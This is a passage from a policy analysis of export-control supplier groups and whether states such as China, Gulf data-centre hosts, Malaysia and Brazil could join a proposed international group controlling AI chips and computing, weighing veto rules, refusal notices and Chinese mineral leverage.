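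Some former targets did help spread the rules to other states. Argentina, as chair in 2003, offered to contact states outside the MTCR and encourage them to follow its guidelines. South Korea chaired the 2004 meeting at which the group refused to admit China, and in January 2017 it led a delegation to Pakistan to explain developments in the regime and learn about Pakistani export controls.

States sometimes restrained their exports without joining. China stopped selling complete missile systems while outside the MTCR, and India accepted the NSG's guidelines without getting a vote. Admission gave a state access to the group's information and a say in its decisions, which the other members could not easily take back. Davis finds that international organisations rarely expel members, and Russia's place in Wassenaar bears this out. Davis also warns that members cannot expect much reform from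 a state that joins mainly for status, and Russia's broken promise on Iran is at least consistent with that.

### What so few cases can show

The four explanations often applied at the same time. Brazil, Russia and South Africa all joined the MTCR in 1995, after the Cold War had ended and the United States had changed its admission policy. Each was changing its government or foreign relations. If Brazil exported responsibly afterwards, its peace with Argentina and its shrunken arms industry may explain this as much as its membership does. India likewise joined export-control groups during a much broader partnership with Washington.

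Admissions are also better documented than refusals. The groups welcome new members in public statements, but outsiders usually learn who was refused, and why, from officials speaking privately. Some states never apply because they expect to be refused. Counting only the states that joined would make the policy of admitting targets look more successful than it was.

The most important evidence concerns sales that members quietly refused, and it is confidential almost everywhere. Most of the available evidence comes from American sources. Sokolski negotiated with South Africa, the State Department's John Wolf argued for China's admission, and much of the evidence about missile transfers comes from US intelligence. This probably makes the US role look larger than it was and hides bargains between other governments.

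### Targets that stayed outside

Pakistan has some of the features that helped other targets gain admission. It has missile and nuclear technology that members don't want it to export, and in March 2018 its officials briefed a Missile Technology Control Regime delegation on new export-control legislation. But it has no sponsor as influential as the United States was for India, and Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear sales make its promises harder to believe. Export denials also hurt it less because China supplied much of what other countries refused to supply.

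**Iran** is further from joining. Bowen lists it among the determined states that export controls failed to stop, and suppliers in Russia, China and North Korea helped it evade the controls. Russia, which has a vote in three of the groups, could perhaps sponsor it, but the United States or any other member could block its admission. Iran would also have to show that it no longer sought the goods the groups exist to deny it.

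**North Korea** had little to lose from American sanctions on its missile exports. It was already under a comprehensive embargo, so the new sanctions were largely symbolic, and the exports were a major source of its income. The Clinton administration opened talks in Berlin in April 1996 and sought North Korea's adherence to the MTCR's guidelines. That November North Korea cancelled a missile test, reportedly under American pressure, but the talks made little further progress. The United States had no leverage over North Korea comparable to South Africa's need for foreign loans or Russia's desire for launch customers.

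**Israel** is the exception among them, since it had close relations with the United States and advanced technology to supply. It agreed to follow the MTCR's guidelines after Washington threatened sanctions on Israeli firms that had worked with South Africa. In 1993 a Clinton administration official hoped that American launch technology might persuade Israel to become a full member, "perhaps" along with India. India joined in 2016, but Israel is still only an adherent. The American demand that new members give up offensive missiles may have discouraged Israel in the 1990s. Israel also had less reason to join, because it already had much of the American cooperation that other targets hoped membership would bring.

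## Whether today's targets could join a compute-supplier group

Members of a compute-supplier group would agree on a list of chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud services to control, and would coordinate which buyers to refuse, as the NSG's members do for nuclear goods. Pax Silica does not do this. The Gulf states, Singapore and other countries that host data centres could probably meet such a group's conditions for joining. China could not join a group whose purpose was to keep it behind in AI. It might join one that tried to keep powerful AI from terrorists or to prevent dangerous training runs, but the United States would then have to accept limits on its own companies.

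### The proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the safety and security standards of a new International AI Agency. Qualifying states could buy enough chips to train the largest models. Members would reassess a state that did not qualify if it changed its policies.

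This entry test is clearer than those of the existing supplier groups because it concerns an applicant's own safety rules. But if members had to reassess by consensus, one member could still delay the entry of a state that had passed the test, much as Italy delayed India's entry to the MTCR.

Belfield expects the agency to start among American allies, without China, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. He argues that his agreement would be less hostile to China than a complete ban on advanced chips, because members could loosen the restrictions once they could verify China's assurances. That argument has weakened since 2024, as Washington now approves some sales of advanced chips to China without asking it to meet such standards. He also expects large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and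 Saudi Arabia to resent any limits the agreement put on their purchases.

The plan depends on comparing advanced chips to enriched uranium. Both are hard to make and go into large facilities that outsiders can detect. In some ways chips are easier to control. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's list, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within months or years, so a buyer cannot stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

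Uranium is easier to control than chips in two other ways. Inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or a harmless one. A customer can also rent a chip in another country without importing it. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

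*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could stop any training run above a set amount of computing. A council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would keep the list of controlled chips, sort buyers into classes and limit how many chips each could buy. Governments of chip-producing countries would also set production quotas, perhaps through a Chip Producers Alliance, modelled partly on OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Unlike the existing supplier groups, this one would fix quantities, so the old complaint that such groups are cartels would be largely accurate.

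Both plans depend on hardware that engineers have not built yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. By one estimate, a meter that counts a chip's calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for that long.

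A group founded soon would therefore have to rely on what data-centre operators already record, such as billing, chip-hours and power use. Software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

Other proposals target China more directly. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) recommends that the United States rally its partners to keep China from getting the chipmaking equipment it needs for its military ambitions.

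### What each target could refuse

An applicant's bargaining power would depend on what it could withhold from a buyer whom the members had refused.

| | Buyers that host data centres | States with part of the supply chain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Singapore | Malaysia, Brazil | |
| Would have to refuse | Computing for barred customers, resale of chips | Materials and services for barred chipmakers | Chinese chips and cloud computing for buyers that others had refused |
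| Would hope to receive | A steadier supply of chips | Fewer licence requirements, a say over the list | Better chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Likeliest objector | United States, over leaks to China | United States, over leaks to China | United States, over China's own AI |

Refusing to rent out computing is harder than refusing to ship a chip. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several providers or countries. None of them would see the whole job, so members would have to tell each other which customers they had refused and how much computing their other customers had bought. Providers could do part of this without reading customers' data, by counting chip-hours and raising an alert when a customer reached a set fraction of the limit.

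In return, host countries would want chips. The MTCR and the NSG give members no right to buy from each other, so a compute-supplier group that copied their rules would offer the Emirates little. Belfield's agreement would offer more, since a state that qualified could build up large amounts of computing power. Host countries would also gain some protection from being undercut by each other, because Belfield thinks states with strict rules would not tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracts business by not applying the rules.

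Foreign companies package and test chips in Malaysia, which also hosts data centres. Brazil has large deposits of rare earths. How much either country could refuse to export as a member depends on which items are on the group's control list. Belfield would control only the best AI chips, about one in 400,000 chips, and the very advanced equipment for making them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also track design software, process gases, high-purity quartz and packaging machines.

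With a longer control list, more states would have exports they could refuse. The group would also be obliged to admit more of those states, and under a consensus rule each would get a veto. Brazil has reason to doubt the value of joining, because its membership of the MTCR and the NSG did not exempt it from the American licence requirement of November 2026.

### China's position in late 2026

Huawei leads China's effort to replace Nvidia's AI chips. Its chief, Eric Xu, said its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although this rests on Huawei's own data. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that the company also said it had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes", each of which links many 910C chips so that they work as one computer.

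Huawei is exploring foreign markets such as Malaysia and Egypt and plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to a 2026 article in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Its products still trail Nvidia's best, and it has few chips to spare. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. Each chip it exports therefore leaves one fewer for Chinese customers. The Chinese government might accept a larger shortage at home to win a friendly country's support, just as it finances reactors in Pakistan.

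China can already withhold minerals. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also restricts gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. The table draws on Global Rift for the rare-earth controls, and on Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) for the other materials.

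| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing since April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium for strong magnets | In force |
| Wider controls announced in October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery and graphite materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 2024 ban on sales to the United States | Dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
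| 2024 ban on sales to American military users | Dual-use goods | In force |

The October 2025 controls also covered products that foreign companies made with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign products made with American chip technology. China's licensing system could therefore do the work that a supplier group requires.

But China uses these controls to bargain. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that China extended both suspensions by only two months while it negotiated a broader trade deal with Washington. Members of a supplier group would want refusals to depend on what a buyer was likely to do with the goods. The United States has not always met that standard either, as when it waived the missile sanctions in 2000. If a compute-supplier group controlled minerals, China would be the main supplier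 and the United States the most obvious target.

China publicly opposes exclusive groupings. Science and Technology Daily wrote in November 2026 that AI governance concerns all of humanity and that a few countries cannot define it. This position could change, since China made similar complaints about the supplier groups and still joined the NSG.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the new American chip rule took effect. They reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that the Chinese account of the talks included a pledge to cooperate more on AI. Trump seemed to want to keep the most sophisticated chips from China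 but go on selling it less advanced products. China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures if the two sides did not resolve their dispute over the chip rule.

Trump and Xi promised at earlier meetings in 2026 to communicate better about AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). That promise is the closest thing the two governments have to a shared purpose for a chip group. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are likely to press for stricter chip controls.

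### One refused order

A hypothetical example shows when an outside chipmaker becomes worth admitting. A member refuses to sell 100,000 AI chips to a buyer in a third country and notifies the other members. They all honour the no-undercut rule, so the buyer turns to a chipmaker outside the group, whose chips each do half the work of a refused one.

| Chips the outside maker can spare in a year | Equivalent in refused chips | Share of the order filled in a year |
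|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| 80,000 | 40,000 | 40% |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 100% |

If a member refused an order for 200,000 chips, a maker outside the group that produced 5,000 a year would need 40 years to fill it, and the members could ignore that maker. If the maker produced 200,000 a year, it could fill the whole order within a year. The member would then lose the sale, and its refusal would achieve little.

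Between these extremes, the members have to compare what admission would bring with what it would cost. Suppose they judge that a new member's veto, and whatever its government demanded for joining, would cost them a fifth of what a fully effective refusal is worth. If the new member always refused such orders, admission would pay once its chipmaker could fill more than a fifth of the order, which takes 40,000 chips a year. If it refused only half the time, admission would prevent only half of the sales, and the threshold would double to 80,000. If the maker's next chip were as good as the refused one, both thresholds would halve. In general, admission pays when:

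share of the order the maker could fill × chance that the new member refuses > cost of admission ÷ value of a fully effective refusal

A chipmaker's capacity alone cannot justify admitting it, because it can fill at most the whole order. If members expect a newcomer to refuse orders half the time, the expected benefit of admitting it is at most half the value of a refusal. If they judge the harm of admitting it to be 60 percent of that value, they should keep it out however many chips it can make.

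The maker can sell each chip only once, so if members refused ten such orders in a year, its 40,000 spare chips would replace only 2 percent of what those orders would have supplied. Its government could raise that share by directing it to export chips that domestic customers wanted.

The location of the buyer matters more than either complication. If the group refuses to sell to a Chinese company that can buy from Huawei instead, admitting China achieves nothing, because China would not refuse its own companies. American chip controls mainly target Chinese buyers, so for now China's membership would be worth little to Washington, however many chips Huawei can make. When China joined the NSG in 2004, by contrast, the buyers that worried the NSG's members were Pakistan and Iran.

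### The case for admitting China

China's membership would be more useful if the members also came to worry about third countries. The Soviet Union helped found the NSG in 1975 while CoCom was still embargoing it. The United States treated it as a target of export controls on computers but as a fellow supplier of reactors, because neither superpower wanted more countries to build nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to help secure Russia's nuclear materials.

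The equivalent danger in AI would be terrorists getting enough chips to run a powerful model, or developers losing control of a model they had trained. China would have its own reasons to prevent both. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose capping everyone's training, a condition China could meet. They see the NPT as a precedent, because states accepted limits on dangerous uses of nuclear technology in exchange for access to safe ones. The United States would also have to accept the cap, which may be a harder concession than admitting China.

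There is also a case for making an offer early, because members can offer China the most while Huawei still trails Nvidia. India already had its own cryogenic engine when it joined the MTCR, so members had less to offer it. But while Huawei is behind, China would have few chips to export, and members would gain little from its agreeing to limit sales. Once Huawei could export in quantity, members would gain more from such limits but have less to offer in return.

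China could strike a bargain earlier by using its minerals, because it can already withhold them. It could promise a steady supply of minerals in exchange for a steady supply of chips. That would be closer to the existing trade truce than to a supplier group, but it would give both governments something to lose.

A smaller arrangement might be enough at first. The United States and China could agree on safeguards for data centres in countries such as Malaysia or Egypt, much as the United States and Japan once did for supercomputers. But American companies distrusted Japan even though it was an American ally.

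### The case against

The existing groups usually asked targets for reforms before admitting them. A group that aimed to preserve an American lead in AI could not set China such a condition, because its members would object to Chinese AI itself. Chen and Tozzi worry about China's military ambitions, and even perfect Chinese export controls would not remove that worry. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, told China Money Network that the Shenzhen meeting would not change the American decision to compete strategically with China.

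Supporters of admission can answer that Washington already allows some AI chip sales to China, so it does not want to deny China all AI chips. But those sales also give China less reason to join, since it got the chips without having to refuse exports to anyone else or explain its own exports to a group.

The consensus rule would slow updates to the control list even if members found a suitable condition. According to Peddie, Huawei now releases chips every year. Wassenaar takes up to three years to add a new item, and at that pace a chip list would fall several generations behind. China could delay updates further by objecting to any that affected its own companies.

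Taiwan is another obstacle. Belfield's agreement needs five producers: Taiwan, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would almost certainly refuse to belong to a group that treated it as an equal state. China could veto Taiwan's membership if it joined first, and would probably stay out if Taiwan was already a member. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" in January 2002, weeks after China joined. A compute-supplier group could do the same, but only if China agreed again.

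Members would also have to decide whether to share refusal notices with China. The notices name suspicious buyers, many of which would be Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. Chinese officials could learn from the notices which front companies American investigators had discovered. If members withheld the notices, China would not know which orders to refuse, and the no-undercut rule would not work.

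### Membership without a veto

Adherence would be the easiest way to include China, because it would give China no vote and no access to the confidential notices. But China's promise to follow the MTCR's guidelines has restrained only some of its missile exports. China might also see adherence as second-class status, and would want something in return.

A group could instead give its members different rights. The governments that control the main steps in chipmaking could set the technical list, while host countries could vote on rules for data centres and receive notices about refused customers. A member could lose its vote on any item that the others were withholding from it. China could then help decide who else should be refused, but could not vote on its own case.

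Members could also sell restricted chips to states that did not qualify for unrestricted ones, which would give partial members some benefit in return for their partial obligations. Belfield describes limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would make it harder to join them into a cluster for training the largest models. Engineers would have to make these limits hard to remove.

Majority voting would deal with blocking more directly. Al Ramiah and colleagues list consensus among Wassenaar's limitations and want binding rules in the long run. If a group of 12 required eight votes to add a new control, China would need four allies to block it.

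But a vote in an informal group cannot make a government refuse a sale. If the other 11 members added a chip to the list over China's objection, China could keep exporting it without facing a court or a penalty. Majority voting would therefore prevent China from vetoing changes to the list, but it would not make China restrict its exports, which was the reason for admitting China. A treaty could bind outvoted members, but countries whose companies stood to lose sales would be slower to sign one.

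Existing suppliers might also insist on a veto. France did so before it joined the NSG, and the Netherlands or South Korea could do the same to protect its chip industry. One compromise would be to require consensus to admit members but only a large majority to update the list. The United States currently avoids the problem by deciding alone which countries' controls are good enough for a licence exemption, but that gives other governments no say and so less reason to help.

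The founders would need to settle the voting rules before they admitted any former target. If decisions required consensus, the first host countries to join could use their veto to keep competitors out, as China has done to India in the NSG, and to block any later attempt to abolish the veto.
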